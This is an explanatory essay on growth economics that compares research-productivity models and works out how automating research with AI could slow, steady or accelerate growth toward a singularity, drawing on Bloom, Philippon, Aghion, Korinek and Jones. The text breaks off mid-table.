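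The main reason is that both series grow fairly steadily, so their correlation is 0.974. If two series grow at constant rates, any λ and β with the right ratio fit equally well. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of data are equivalent to about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. The estimate of r is much more precise, but only if we assume that research raises productivity. The data are good evidence of how large that effect is if it exists, but poor evidence that it exists.

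It is also hard to decide which research to count. Better lighting, for example, came from work on electric generators as well as on light bulbs, and Bloom and colleagues dropped lighting as a case because they could not identify all the relevant research. When a field is new, a narrow measure can grow much faster than a broad one, which would make β look higher than it is.

Trammell raises a further objection from a 2025 paper by Aghion and co-authors. Evidence that individual products become harder to improve does not rule out the models based on the research share. When a product becomes too hard to improve, firms could replace it with a new one that can still be improved. Growth could then continue with a constant number of researchers per product, even though β is above zero for each product.

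Other critics question the use of percentages. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, an early comment on the paper, asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Philippon recounts a version of this objection for Moore's law, which is that the number of transistors each researcher adds per year has increased a lot. That increase is compatible with Bloom and colleagues' finding, and it is what we should expect if β is about 0.2. For chips, the answer to the question in the paper's title therefore depends on whether progress is measured as percentage growth or as the number of transistors added.

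Changing the unit helps much less for the whole economy. If productivity rises by the same amount every year while research effort increases thirtyfold, the gain per researcher still falls by a factor of thirty. Either β is above 1, additional researchers contribute very little, or the measure of research effort is badly wrong.

### Does productivity grow by constant amounts?

Philippon's case for additive growth starts with American productivity after the Second World War. If productivity, A, is set to 1 in 1947, it rises by about 0.0245 each year. That is 2.45% growth at first, but by 2019 A is about 2.8 and the same increment is only 0.9%. If growth is additive, the slowdown in productivity growth would need no special explanation, because the growth rate was never constant.

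Philippon fits an exponential model and an additive one to productivity data from 1947 to 1983, then uses each to predict the next 36 years. Both fit the first period about equally well. After 1983, the additive forecast stays close to actual productivity, while the exponential forecast is much too high. A good fit to past data is weak evidence for exponential growth because, at ordinary growth rates, the two curves take at least a decade to separate.

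A single split could be a lucky choice, so Philippon also makes forecasts from every year in a longer dataset covering 23 countries from 1890 to 2019. Each forecast uses only earlier data, and the estimated trend can change over time. In ten-year forecasts, the exponential model's errors are on average 30% to 60% larger than the additive model's, and the additive model does better in every country. Productivity in South Korea, Taiwan and Thailand also follows a fairly straight line, despite very fast growth.

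Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, formally compare the exponential and additive models. They start with a 90% probability that the exponential model is right and update it according to how well each model predicts American productivity ten years ahead. The probability hardly moves until the 1970s, but by 2022, when the data end, it strongly favours the additive model. The exponential model's mean squared error is more than twice the additive model's (0.158 against 0.068). The conclusion also holds for forecasts five and fifteen years ahead, and for several other ways of modelling the trend.

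Abroad, the additive model does better in most countries but not all. The paper's text names Ireland as the notable exception, but in its table of forecast errors, Greece is the only country where the additive model does worse. The results for China are inconclusive because its productivity stagnated until about 1980 and then rose rapidly.

Jones and colleagues also find that professional forecasters' ten-year predictions are closer to the additive model. I put less weight on this because forecasters who believed in exponential growth but kept lowering their estimate of the rate would produce similar numbers.

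### Breaks and other objections

Constant increments cannot describe all of economic history. If we extend the postwar line backwards, American productivity reaches zero around the start of the twentieth century. The size of the increments must therefore have changed. Philippon finds a break around 1930, after factories and homes had widely adopted electricity. With A set to 1 in 1890, the yearly increment is 0.017 before the break and 0.057 after it.

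For earlier centuries, Philippon estimates British productivity from income per person, a much rougher measure. He finds almost no growth before about 1650, then a small constant increment until about 1830, and then an increment roughly four times as large until the First World War.

Philippon proposes that growth is additive within an era, but that a major technology occasionally starts a new era with larger increments. In this hybrid model, a new era has a 0.5% to 1% chance of starting each year, and its increment is proportional to the level of technology when it starts. Growth is therefore additive over decades and partly exponential over centuries. The model gives no strong reason to expect constant increments to continue through another technological revolution.

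A line that can bend is also much easier to fit to data than a straight one. Callum Jones and colleagues respond by allowing breaks in the exponential model too. The additive model still performs better, even with only one break to the exponential model's two. This is a good answer to the worry that the additive model does better only because of its breaks, but it does not help anyone predict the next break.

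The result also depends on how economists treat education. Philippon finds constant increments when total factor productivity includes the effect of a better-educated workforce. Without this effect, the increments appear to shrink slightly, though the trend is not statistically significant. If the twentieth century's rise in education cannot happen again, future increments could be smaller.

Constant increments also do not explain every slowdown. The euro area's average annual increment, measured in units of American productivity in 1947, fell from 0.037 before 1991 to 0.016 afterwards, and Japan's fell from 0.029 to 0.012. The American increment rose from 0.023 to 0.027.

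My main reservation is that the research equation could still hold even if a constant growth rate is rejected. In the worked example above, β is 2 and growth is exponential in the long run, but for the first 20 years after the number of researchers doubles, dA/dt rises only from 0.020 to 0.021. An economist with 20 years of noisy data would probably call this additive growth. Callum Jones and colleagues say they could not reject models that curve upwards less strongly than an exponential.

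### What constant increments imply for rising difficulty

If research effort is constant, the research equation produces constant increments only when β is exactly 1, because only then does A^(1−β) stay the same as A rises. Each discovery then makes it neither easier nor harder to add a given amount to A later.

Philippon illustrates the difference between additive and exponential growth by imagining that the American productivity boom of the 1930s had come 20 years earlier. With exponential growth, total factor productivity would now be 58% higher and GDP about twice as high. With additive growth, productivity would be 10% higher and GDP about 15% higher. The additive result seems much more plausible. Exponential growth would require a better microscope to lead to new medicines, those medicines to lead to better microscopes, and so on.

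Callum Jones and colleagues conclude from their results that β is close to 1 (in their notation, φ = 1 − β is close to zero). But this follows only if effective research effort has been constant. If effort has grown, difficulty must have risen faster to keep the increments from growing too.

The equation for the movement of g shows by how much. If A rises by a constant amount b per year, then g = b/A, which falls at the same proportional rate as A rises. So (dg/dt)/g = −g. Setting this equal to λn − βg gives

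β = 1 + λn/g

With the postwar averages of 5.15% for n and 1.41% for g, β is about 1 + 3.65λ. A λ of 1 gives a β of 4.65, and a λ of 0.5 gives 2.8. For any positive λ, β is above 1 and the returns ratio is below 0.27, its value under a constant growth rate. So additive growth strengthens the case for rising difficulty if we accept Bloom and colleagues' measure of research effort.

These values apply when A is total factor productivity, and they change if A is defined differently. If A is instead labour-augmenting technology, which multiplies only labour, and labour has a weight of 0.7, then β is 0.7 times as large. Constant increments in total factor productivity at constant research effort then correspond to a β of 0.7 instead of 1. The returns ratio r rises by the inverse factor, from 0.27 to 0.39. Two papers can therefore report different values of β and r from the same data because they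 define A differently.

No fixed β can keep increments constant if research effort goes on growing exponentially, because the formula requires a higher β as g falls. If effort grows by 5.15% a year and λ is 1, β would have to be 3.1 when productivity grows by 2.45% a year and 6.2 when it grows by 1%. With a fixed β, the growth rate eventually settles at λn/β, and the increments start growing as well.

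Philippon acknowledges that a growing number of researchers can overturn the additive result, and suggests a different research equation as one solution. In this equation, a stock of knowledge K increases each year by an amount proportional to research effort, and productivity is its logarithm, A = ln K. If research effort grows at the rate n, so does K in the long run, and A rises by n each year. One possible reason for the logarithm is that researchers try ideas at random and only the best one counts. If the quality of ideas follows an exponential distribution, the best idea improves by a constant amount each time the number of attempts doubles.

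In this version, β equals 1 + A, so it rises as technology advances. Each doubling of research effort eventually adds the same amount to A, whereas with a fixed β it multiplies A by the same factor. The two versions could look alike over a few decades, but their results would differ greatly if research effort suddenly increased a thousandfold.

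## What full automation of research does to the growth rate

So far, the growth rate of research effort, L, has been set outside the model. When AI systems do all the research, technology, A, adds to research effort, so L depends on A.

### Replacing researchers with computing power

In the simplest case, research has only one input, which is the work of AI systems. A now stands for algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do, and C is the computing power used for research. With suitable units, research effort is

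L = C · A

Doubling either C or A doubles the number of AI researchers. Ord describes this substitution as the key step by which recent models get hyperbolic growth out of Jones's research equation. Substituting C · A for L gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

g = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

With C fixed, doubling A doubles the number of researchers, which multiplies g by 2^λ, but also makes further progress harder, which divides g by 2^β. The net effect depends on r, which is λ divided by β. If r is below 1, growth slows as technology advances. If r equals 1, g stays constant and A grows exponentially. If r is above 1, growth accelerates.

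Full automation raises the elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β, so progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find.

Other papers write the same threshold differently. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) states it as φ + λ > 1, where φ is 1 − β. Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Ord's r and the returns ratio r pass 1 at the same point, but elsewhere they can differ a lot. For example, if λ is 0.5 and β is 0.2, the returns ratio is 2.5 and Ord's r is 1.3.

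### How quickly growth accelerates

With C fixed, research effort grows at the same rate as A, so n equals g in the earlier equation for the movement of the growth rate, which becomes

(dg/dt)/g = (λ − β) · g

The solution is simplest in terms of 1/g, which changes at the constant rate −(λ − β). Therefore

g(t) = g₀ / (1 − (λ − β) · g₀ · t)

where g₀ is the initial growth rate. If λ is larger than β, the denominator reaches zero and the growth rate becomes infinite at

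t* = 1 / ((λ − β) · g₀)

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones derive a date of this kind for an economy in which machines produce all new ideas. Their simplified version is dA/dt = A^(1+φ), which has a singularity at time 1/(φ · A₀^φ). This is the same formula with λ = 1, because φ = 1 − β and the initial growth rate is A₀^φ.

As an illustration, Chan and colleagues use a λ − β of 0.39, based on estimates for three areas of AI research, and an efficiency that currently doubles every 4.5 months, which is a growth rate of ln 2/4.5, or 0.154 a month. The singularity then comes after 1/(0.39 × 0.154), or about 16.65 months.

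| Months | Growth rate, relative to start | Doubling time at that growth rate | A, relative to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.5 months | 1 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 2.9 months | 3.1 |
| 12 | 3.6 | 1.3 months | 26 |
| 15 | 10 | 14 days | 380 |
| 16 | 26 | 5 days | 4,100 |
| 16.5 | 114 | 1.2 days | 186,000 |

The doubling time falls by 0.27 months every month, so it reaches zero on a definite date, the singularity. Most of the acceleration comes late, with the growth rate having only doubled by the halfway point.

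The date of the singularity also depends on what "doubles every 4.5 months" means. The calculation above uses it to set the initial growth rate. Because growth accelerates immediately, A first doubles after 3.94 months. Li and colleagues calculate that if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the singularity moves to 19 months. Chan and colleagues use this second reading. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before, and the growth rate reaches ten times its initial value after about 17 months.

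The value of λ − β matters far more. Halving it to 0.195 doubles the time to the singularity, to 33 months, and at 0.039 the singularity is almost 14 years away. A small error in either λ or β can therefore change the date by years when the two are close.

Chan and colleagues also point out that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits. Suppose that efficiency can rise a thousandfold and then stops. In the example, the growth rate could reach at most 1,000^0.39, or about 15 times its initial value, just before progress stopped after 15.5 months. At that rate, progress that would initially have taken a year would take three and a half weeks. The size of the acceleration would depend on how much room for improvement there was, which the formula for t* does not take into account.

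### When growth slows after automation

Now let λ be 0.8 and β be 1, so r is 0.8. If efficiency again doubles every 4.5 months at first, then

g(t) = 0.154 / (1 + 0.0308 · t)

with t in months. The growth rate halves in about 32 months. After five years, efficiency takes almost 13 months to double, but it is already about 190 times its initial level. A constant number of human researchers, starting from the same growth rate, would have raised it only tenfold. Automation can therefore make a large difference even when it does not produce lasting acceleration.

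This comparison assumes that research effort doesn't jump when AI takes over research, but it probably would. Leading developers now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as present systems, one leading developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

With a λ of 0.8, even a tenfold jump in effort would immediately raise the growth rate 6.3-fold. The growth rate would then fall, halving in about five months, but after a year efficiency would be roughly 410 times its initial level, compared with 26 times in the accelerating example, which has no jump. When r is below 1, growth eventually slows, but there could still be an enormous burst of progress first.

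The size of this burst depends on how well research can be divided among many workers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that standard models wrongly assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. More researchers help only if they can work on different useful tasks at the same time and combine the results. If λ falls as the number of researchers rises, the initial jump is smaller, and r can fall below 1 even if β stays the same. This seems like a serious problem for any forecast that takes λ from a period with thousands of researchers and applies it to millions.

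### When computing power keeps growing

The formulas below are the author's own derivation from the research equation. Suppose that computing power grows at a constant rate n_C. Its contribution to research effort adds a term to the equation for g:

(dg/dt)/g = λ · n_C − (β − λ) · g

If β is larger than λ, the two terms balance when

g = λ · n_C / (β − λ)

Growth moves towards this rate whether it starts above or below it, as it did towards λn/β with human researchers. Automation replaces β with the smaller number β − λ, because each improvement now adds researchers who offset part of the increase in difficulty.

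If research is fully automated, with the same λ of 0.8 and β of 1, and computing power grows by 30% a year, the steady growth rate of efficiency is 0.8 × 0.3/0.2, or 1.2 a year, and efficiency doubles about every seven months. If people did the research and their number grew by 30% a year, the steady rate would be 0.24 a year, one fifth of the automated rate, and efficiency would take almost three years to double.

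Each round of feedback is weaker than the last, so growth doesn't accelerate forever. A 1% increase in computing power eventually raises efficiency by r percent, here 0.8%. This has the same effect as 0.8% more researchers, who raise efficiency by a further 0.64%, and so on. The sum 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + … approaches 4, so every 1% of growth in computing power produces 4% of growth in efficiency. When r is 1 or more, the rounds do not shrink and their sum is infinite.

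A permanently higher growth rate therefore needs permanent growth in computing power. If C stops growing, g falls towards zero, as in the previous example. (Aghion and colleagues find that gradual automation can also raise growth permanently without an explosion, because a fixed number of people can concentrate on fewer and fewer remaining research tasks.)

If λ equals β, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, at the rate λ · n_C, and A grows doubly exponentially. Aghion and colleagues call this a "Type I" explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. They call a finite-time singularity a "Type II" explosion.

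If λ is larger than β, growing computing power brings the singularity forward to

t* = ln(1 + λ · n_C / ((λ − β) · g₀)) / (λ · n_C)

Chan and colleagues' 0.39 is the difference between a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values and computing power that doubles every year, the singularity comes after 10.5 months instead of 16.65. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6. That is hard to reconcile with the usual view that additional researchers partly duplicate each other's work, and Ord's version of the equation does not allow a λ above 1. Under that limit, growth could accelerate only if β were below 1.

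### How automation changes each research equation

The table compares the earlier research equations, assuming that L = CA and C is fixed after automation. An asterisk marks the author's own derivation.

| Research equation | Growth with a fixed number of people | Growth when the number of people rises at rate n | Growth after full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romer (λ = 1, β = 0) | Constant rate | Rate rises exponentially, without a singularity | Singularity after 1/g₀* |
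| Jones (β above 0) | Rate falls towards zero | Rate settles at λn/β | Slows, is steady or accelerates, depending on whether r is below, at or above 1 |
| Constant increments (β = 1) | Same amount added every year | Rate settles at λn | Slows if λ is below 1, exponential if λ is 1, singularity if λ is above 1* |
| Philippon's logarithmic version (λ = 1, β = 1 + A) | Yearly increments shrink | Yearly increments settle at n | Slows* |
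| Research share (β = 0 for each product) | Constant rate for each product | Constant rate for each product if the number of products rises in step | Singularity if the number of products is fixed, constant rate for each product if it rises in step with AI researchers* |

Romer's equation produces the most explosive growth because nothing in it offsets the growing number of AI researchers. Efficiency that initially doubles every 4.5 months would become infinite in 6.5 months.

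Constant increments in the past are consistent with several very different predictions about growth after automation. If β and λ are both 1, each improvement adds the same amount to research effort, and therefore to the speed of progress, so additive growth becomes exponential. In Philippon's logarithmic version, β is always above λ, so automation cannot make growth accelerate when computing power is fixed.

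The research-share models are harder to extend because their predictions depend on how many products the AI researchers work on. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* considers two possibilities. In one, the production of a good can improve only so fast, however many researchers work on it. Output could then grow at most doubly exponentially, as robots built more robots and better technology steadily sped this up. In the other, firms have spread research over far too many products. Automated researchers who concentrated on a few products could then produce hyperbolic growth, even if there were no more of them than there were human researchers generations ago.

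Trammell considers the second possibility much less plausible because the missed gains would be so large. According to *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026), these models imply, under standard assumptions, that permanently reducing product variety to its early modern level would bring a welfare gain equivalent to a roughly hundredfold level increase.

### Is a more efficient AI equivalent to more researchers?

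Writing L as C · A treats research ability as a quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Karthik Tadepalli argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this is implausible. It would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. AI can become more efficient, so that it produces more with the same computing power on tasks it already does, and more capable, so that it can do a larger share of the tasks. Both efficiency and capability depend on an overall level of AI technology, A. Efficiency is proportional to A^η, and the share of tasks that only people can do is A^(−μ). The numbers of people and chips are fixed.

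The tasks are complements, so doing much more of one cannot fully make up for doing too little of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another, and lies between 0 and 1. When σ is 0, research requires all tasks in fixed proportions.

These assumptions put two upper limits on research effort. It cannot exceed the combined supply of human and AI work, which eventually grows in proportion to A^η. It also cannot exceed what people could support if AI work were unlimited, which is

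H / (human-only share)^(1/(1−σ))

where H is the number of people. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, all the people can move to the remaining tenth and put ten times as much work into each. With a σ of 0, unlimited computing power could therefore raise research effort at most tenfold. With a σ of 0.5, the limit is a hundredfold, because plentiful work on the automated tasks partly makes up for scarce human work on the others.

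As A rises, this second limit grows in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)), and research effort eventually follows whichever limit grows more slowly. Lasting acceleration therefore requires both

λ · η > β and λ · μ/(1 − σ) > β

If only the efficiency condition holds, AI does its tasks more and more efficiently, but the tasks left to humans limit total output. Economists call this the Baumol effect. If only the capability condition holds, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips must be divided among them.

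Suppose that λ and η are 1 and β is 0.8. In the simple model, r is then 1.25, which implies a singularity. But if σ is 0.5 and μ is 0.3, the capability limit grows only in proportion to A^0.6. The growth rate of A eventually becomes proportional to A^(0.6−0.8), or A^(−0.2), so it falls as A rises. Growth might still accelerate at first, while computing power is scarcer than human work, so early acceleration would not show that both conditions held.

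Tadepalli's argument does not refute the simple model under full automation, because his model assumes that people always have some tasks left. He notes that studying full automation would need a different model. If we set the human-only share to zero in his equations anyway, the capability condition disappears and the efficiency condition remains. When η is 1, the efficiency condition is the same as the condition that r is above 1. The simple model therefore seems reasonable once AI can do every research task about as well as people can, but it can be badly wrong before then.

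His model also does not fully solve the problem of quality and quantity. Within each task, it still treats excellent work as a larger amount of adequate work, so an AI system that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task.

Chan and colleagues suggest that better AI might raise research effort more than proportionally, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. Under full automation, we can write this as L = C · A^η with η above 1. Growth then accelerates when λη is above β. With a λ of 0.8 and a β of 1, an η of 1.5 turns slowing growth into accelerating growth. In the 16.65-month example, however, an η below 0.72 removes the acceleration. The relationship between better AI and research effort can therefore matter as much as λ and β, and we cannot estimate it from historical data on human researchers.

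Ord treats the simple model as something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also make themselves more intelligent whenever that helped more than becoming cheaper to run. This argument is persuasive if research needs only AI work. But *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* finds that if computing power for research is fixed and research labour is a poor substitute for it, a software-only explosion requires φ to be above 1 (a negative β), meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. In that case, even a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion.

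## Partial automation, capital and several sectors

The simple model of full automation has one technology, one research input and a fixed supply of chips. In practice, people still do many research tasks, the economy has to use part of its output to build the machines that do the rest, and progress in one field helps research in others. All three facts change the condition for accelerating growth.

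### When machines have to be built

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) model an economy in which machines do some tasks and people do the others, in research as well as in the production of goods. A is total factor productivity, and K is the capital stock, which includes the machines. Rewritten with λ and β, their equations are

Y = A · K^a · L^(1−a)

dA/dt = δ · (K^b · S^(1−b))^λ · A^(1−β)

L is the number of people who make goods and S the number of researchers, both constant. Machines do a share a of the tasks in goods production and a share b of the tasks in research. Society invests a fixed fraction of output in new capital.

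The feedback now runs through investment. If A is permanently 1% higher, output rises by 1%, part of the extra output becomes new capital, the new capital raises output again by a percent of its own increase, and so on. These rounds add up to 1/(1−a) percent more capital. The extra capital increases research effort by b/(1−a) percent, and more research effort eventually raises A by r times as much, where r is λ/β. Growth therefore accelerates if

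r · b / (1 − a) > 1

When machines do all the research and none of the other work, b is 1, a is 0, and the condition becomes the familiar r > 1. Aghion and colleagues prove that an economy above the threshold reaches a finite-time singularity even if people still do some tasks in both research and production.

The table shows what share of research tasks machines would have to take over.

| Share of goods tasks done by machines | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.32 |
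|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 33% | 65% | impossible |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | impossible |
| 70% | 15% | 30% | 94% |
| 90% | 5% | 10% | 31% |

The last column uses Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the American economy. Capital earns about 35% of American business income, which puts the country roughly in the first row. On that estimate, automating research would not be enough unless machines also took over about two thirds of the tasks in ordinary production.

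In the worked case of Aghion and colleagues, a, b and β are all one half. With λ at 1, r is 2 and the left side of the condition is also 2, so growth accelerates. Their condition does not give the speed, but it follows from the two equations. If capital doesn't wear out, capital and technology soon grow in a fixed proportion, and the growth rate of A then rises in proportion to A raised to the power

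(λb − β(1−a)) / (1 − a + λb)

This is 0.25 in the worked case. If A initially grows by 2% a year, capital grows by 3% and output by 3.5%. The growth rate of A reaches 4% after 100 years and 8% after 150, and the singularity comes after 200. Growth can therefore accelerate very slowly even after the threshold is crossed.

The result depends on what kind of technology A measures. Aghion and colleagues allow A to enter goods production with any exponent and find that the worked case explodes only if the exponent is above one half. For total factor productivity, the exponent is 1 by definition. For labour-augmenting technology, it would be one half in this case, so the same β would put the economy at the threshold.

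Automating production but not research leads to a "Type I" explosion, in which growth accelerates without a singularity. When machines do every task in production, output is A times K, and its growth rate is the growth rate of A, plus the saving rate times A, minus the depreciation rate. Suppose that society saves 20% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year, people improve A by 1% a year, and a unit of capital initially produces 0.3 units of output a year. Output initially grows by 1 + 6 − 5 = 2% a year. A doubles about every 70 years, so growth rises to 8% after 70 years and 20% after 140. If machines also did even a small fixed share of the research, this economy would have a singularity, because 1 − a is zero and the condition holds for any positive b.

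### Tasks that people still do

The exponents a and b imply an elasticity of substitution between tasks of exactly 1, which is a strong assumption. Enough machine work can then make up for any shortage of human work. Aghion and colleagues think it more natural to assume an elasticity σ below 1, because above 1 researchers are not needed and capital accumulation can produce an explosion without further automation.

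When σ is below 1, the tasks still done by researchers limit progress, as in Tadepalli's model. If σ is 0.5 and the manual share of research tasks falls from a half to a quarter, effective research effort eventually quadruples. With an r of 0.32, this eventually raises A by 56%. Because some tasks stay manual, growth rises only temporarily, as with any one-off increase in research effort.

Suppose instead that automation continues, with machines taking over a fraction x of the remaining manual tasks every year. Human effort per manual task then rises, and effective research effort grows by x/(1−σ) a year even if the number of researchers is constant. If x is 1% and σ is 0.5, effective effort grows by 2% a year. With a λ of 1 and a β of 3.1, A then grows by about 0.65% a year. This growth is steady and can continue as long as there are tasks left to automate. It accelerates only if automation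 speeds up.

Aghion and colleagues list further obstacles that would remain even if machines could do all cognitive work. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly and are close to limits set by thermodynamics. If production needs both and σ is below 1, power plants determine how fast output can grow. Good ideas may also run out. A machine may fish better than a person, but it "wouldn't change what is in the pond". However, part of the measured β may reflect the time people need to learn existing knowledge. A machine that could absorb far more of that knowledge might face a lower β than human researchers, so historical estimates could be too pessimistic about automated research.

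The last obstacle is economic. In one version of the model, machines do the first step of each innovation and people do the second. As machines speed up the first step, the displacement effect of the quality-ladder model gets stronger, so firms have less reason to pay people for the second step. In the limit, innovation tapers off.

### An automation index that is separate from A

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) explains where the shares a and b come from. It ranks elementary tasks by complexity, preferably measured by the computing power a machine needs to do them. The automation index, I, is the complexity of the hardest task that machines can do. Capital can do every task up to I, and only people can do the rest.

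Like the share of automated tasks, the index is separate from A. It determines which tasks machines can do, while A multiplies the output of the whole economy. Korinek and Suh let I grow exponentially at a rate set outside the model, in line with trends such as Moore's law. The same index applies to research and production, but research may contain a larger proportion of complex tasks, so b can be lower than a.

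Their Proposition 11 states that A and output follow a super-exponential path to a singularity once I reaches a level at which

b / ((1 − a) · β) > 1

This is the condition of Aghion and colleagues with λ and the exponent on A both set to 1, except that the shares now change over time, so an economy can start below the threshold and cross it later. The proof assumes a constant saving rate, a constant division of capital between research and production, and no depreciation.

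A steadily growing index can thus turn slow growth into accelerating growth without a jump in A. If the two shares are always equal and β is 3.1, the threshold is about 76% of tasks. In the simulations by Korinek and Suh, machines start out doing 61% of production tasks. If they took over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, as in the "business-as-usual" scenario, they would pass the threshold after about 47 years. If they took over all the remaining tasks at an even pace within 20 years, they would pass it after seven and a half years.

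Not much has to happen at that point. If both shares stopped at 80% while A was growing by 1% a year, the formula for the speed of acceleration implies a singularity after roughly 550 years. Faster acceleration would require higher shares, lower difficulty or both.

Korinek and Suh emphasise that enough automation of production satisfies the condition for any finite β and any positive b. If β were 3.1 and machines did only 5% of research, they would need to do 98.4% of production to meet it. This result follows from assuming that σ is 1, which the proposition does for tractability. Elsewhere in the paper, Korinek and Suh generally set σ below 1.

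They also warn that land, minerals and energy may eventually limit both production and research. If such a fixed factor had a weight of 10% in production, as it does in a separate simulation they run, 1 − a could not fall below 0.1. An explosion would then require b to exceed 0.1 times β, or 31% of research tasks in the example, even if machines did everything else. With σ below 1, the fixed factor would be a much tighter limit.

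### Smooth switching and sudden blocks of automation

In these models, someone has to decide when a machine replaces a person. Suppose that a laboratory pays people $100 for a test, and a machine does the same test for $150. As the machine improves, its cost per test falls smoothly. The laboratory switches when that cost reaches $100, so it saves nothing at first and then saves more as the machine keeps getting cheaper.

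Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, prove this result for a whole economy. When productivity, wages and the cost of capital all change smoothly, firms switch each task at the point where the two costs are equal, so the switch itself adds nothing to total factor productivity. Productivity growth is then

capital's income share × improvement in machines + labour's income share × improvement in people + other improvements

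Automation still matters a great deal, because it moves tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly.

A sudden block of automation does add productivity at once. Suppose a new system can do tasks that account for 5% of an economy's costs, at 40% of what people charge. If firms can get enough machines, switching cuts total costs by about 3%. If the machines' cost had instead fallen smoothly to the human cost and then a further 60%, productivity would eventually have risen by about the same amount, but the accounts would have recorded the gain as better machines.

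The length of the accounting period has a similar effect. Jones and Tonetti compare the problem with measuring how much new firms contribute to growth. A firm that later becomes very large contributes almost nothing in its first year, but if all firms founded since 1900 count as new, they account for nearly all growth. Likewise, an economist who looks at automation a decade at a time will credit it with improvements that one working in continuous time credits to machines. The continuous and stepwise descriptions can therefore give the same path for A but attribute it to completely different causes.

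Even a sudden advance in capability may affect production gradually. Korinek and Suh consider a block of tasks that can suddenly be automated, but only with a special kind of capital, such as AI chips. At first none of this capital exists, so people still do all the tasks. While firms accumulate chips, wages fall and chips earn very high returns. Wages start to rise again once people have completely left those tasks. Output doesn't jump when the index I does, because output depends on how many chips are installed.

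### What past automation implies

Jones and Tonetti use their equation to explain American productivity growth. In private business, total factor productivity rose by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. Labour-augmenting productivity rose by 2.3% a year, while capital-augmenting productivity fell by 1.0%. When machines take over more tasks, firms spread the capital stock more thinly, which makes capital look less productive even if the machines themselves have not got worse. People then concentrate on fewer tasks, which makes labour look more productive.

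After removing this effect, the improvement in people and all other sources of growth together contributed an estimated −0.1% a year. Machines improved faster than people by at least 3 percentage points a year. If machines had improved just as quickly but had been confined to the tasks they did in 1950, 87% of the growth in productivity would not have happened. Improving machines at the same tasks adds little if people still do the other tasks at the old speed.

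The calculation relies on two uncertain inputs. No official statistics record which tasks firms automate each year, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool for an estimate, which they call a "heroic measurement". Their published figures imply that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining manual tasks each year. They also assume a σ of 0.3, based partly on studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour.

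They cite the income that computers earn as evidence for a low σ. Computers have become enormously more powerful, but their share of business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, as it should if cheap computing is a poor substitute for everything else. With a σ of 0.3, infinite computing on the tasks that computers already do would raise output by only about 1.3% if other inputs did not change.

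To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti use a model in which research produces better machines, which take over more tasks, including research tasks. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, economic growth accelerates for at least 50 years but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In a second version, AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where total factor productivity grew by 12.8% a year between 1987 and 2017. Income then becomes infinite around 2060, but only when machines take over the last tasks that hold back output.

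The preliminary numbers have changed a lot between drafts. The January 2026 draft used a σ of 0.5 and put the gap between machines and people at 5 percentage points or more. In that draft, freezing the set of automated tasks in 1950 removed essentially all productivity growth, and future growth rose to at least 5% a year in every scenario. The late March draft has the smaller gap, the 87% figure and the slower baseline. The qualitative claim that manual tasks slow the acceleration appears in both drafts, but the projected growth rates should carry little weight until the estimates of automation improve.

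### Several technologies that improve each other

The models so far have a single A, but better software can help design chips, better chips run more software, and both raise the output that pays for research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of each feedback loop by multiplying the elasticities along it, then add the strengths of separate loops.

Suppose that A is a developer's algorithmic efficiency, β is 1 and λ is 0.7. A 1% rise in A gives the developer 1% more AI researchers, which speeds up progress by 0.7%. This loop has a strength of 1 × 0.7, or 0.7. The same improvement also raises revenue by, say, 0.6%, and the developer spends the extra revenue on 0.6% more computing power for research. That loop has a strength of 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42. The direct effect of A on further progress is 1 − β, which is zero. The total is 1.12, so growth accelerates, although neither loop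 would be strong enough by itself. (The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that revenue turns into working chips without delay.)

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to a network of research sectors. Research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, which creates a technological loop. Higher output also funds more research, which creates an economic loop. In the model, growth generally becomes super-exponential when the combined strength of the two loops exceeds the diminishing returns to research.

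A small example, which is not from their paper, shows how sectors with little automation can matter. AI work equals the number of chips times the performance of each chip times the efficiency of the software. AI does all software research, 5% of chip research and 5% of everything else, and spending on chips rises in proportion to output. The returns ratio is 5 for chips, in line with the rough estimate from Moore's law, and 0.3 for the wider economy. The table shows the percentage by which each loop eventually raises AI work when AI work starts out 1% higher.

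| Loop | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| More AI work improves software | r for software | r |
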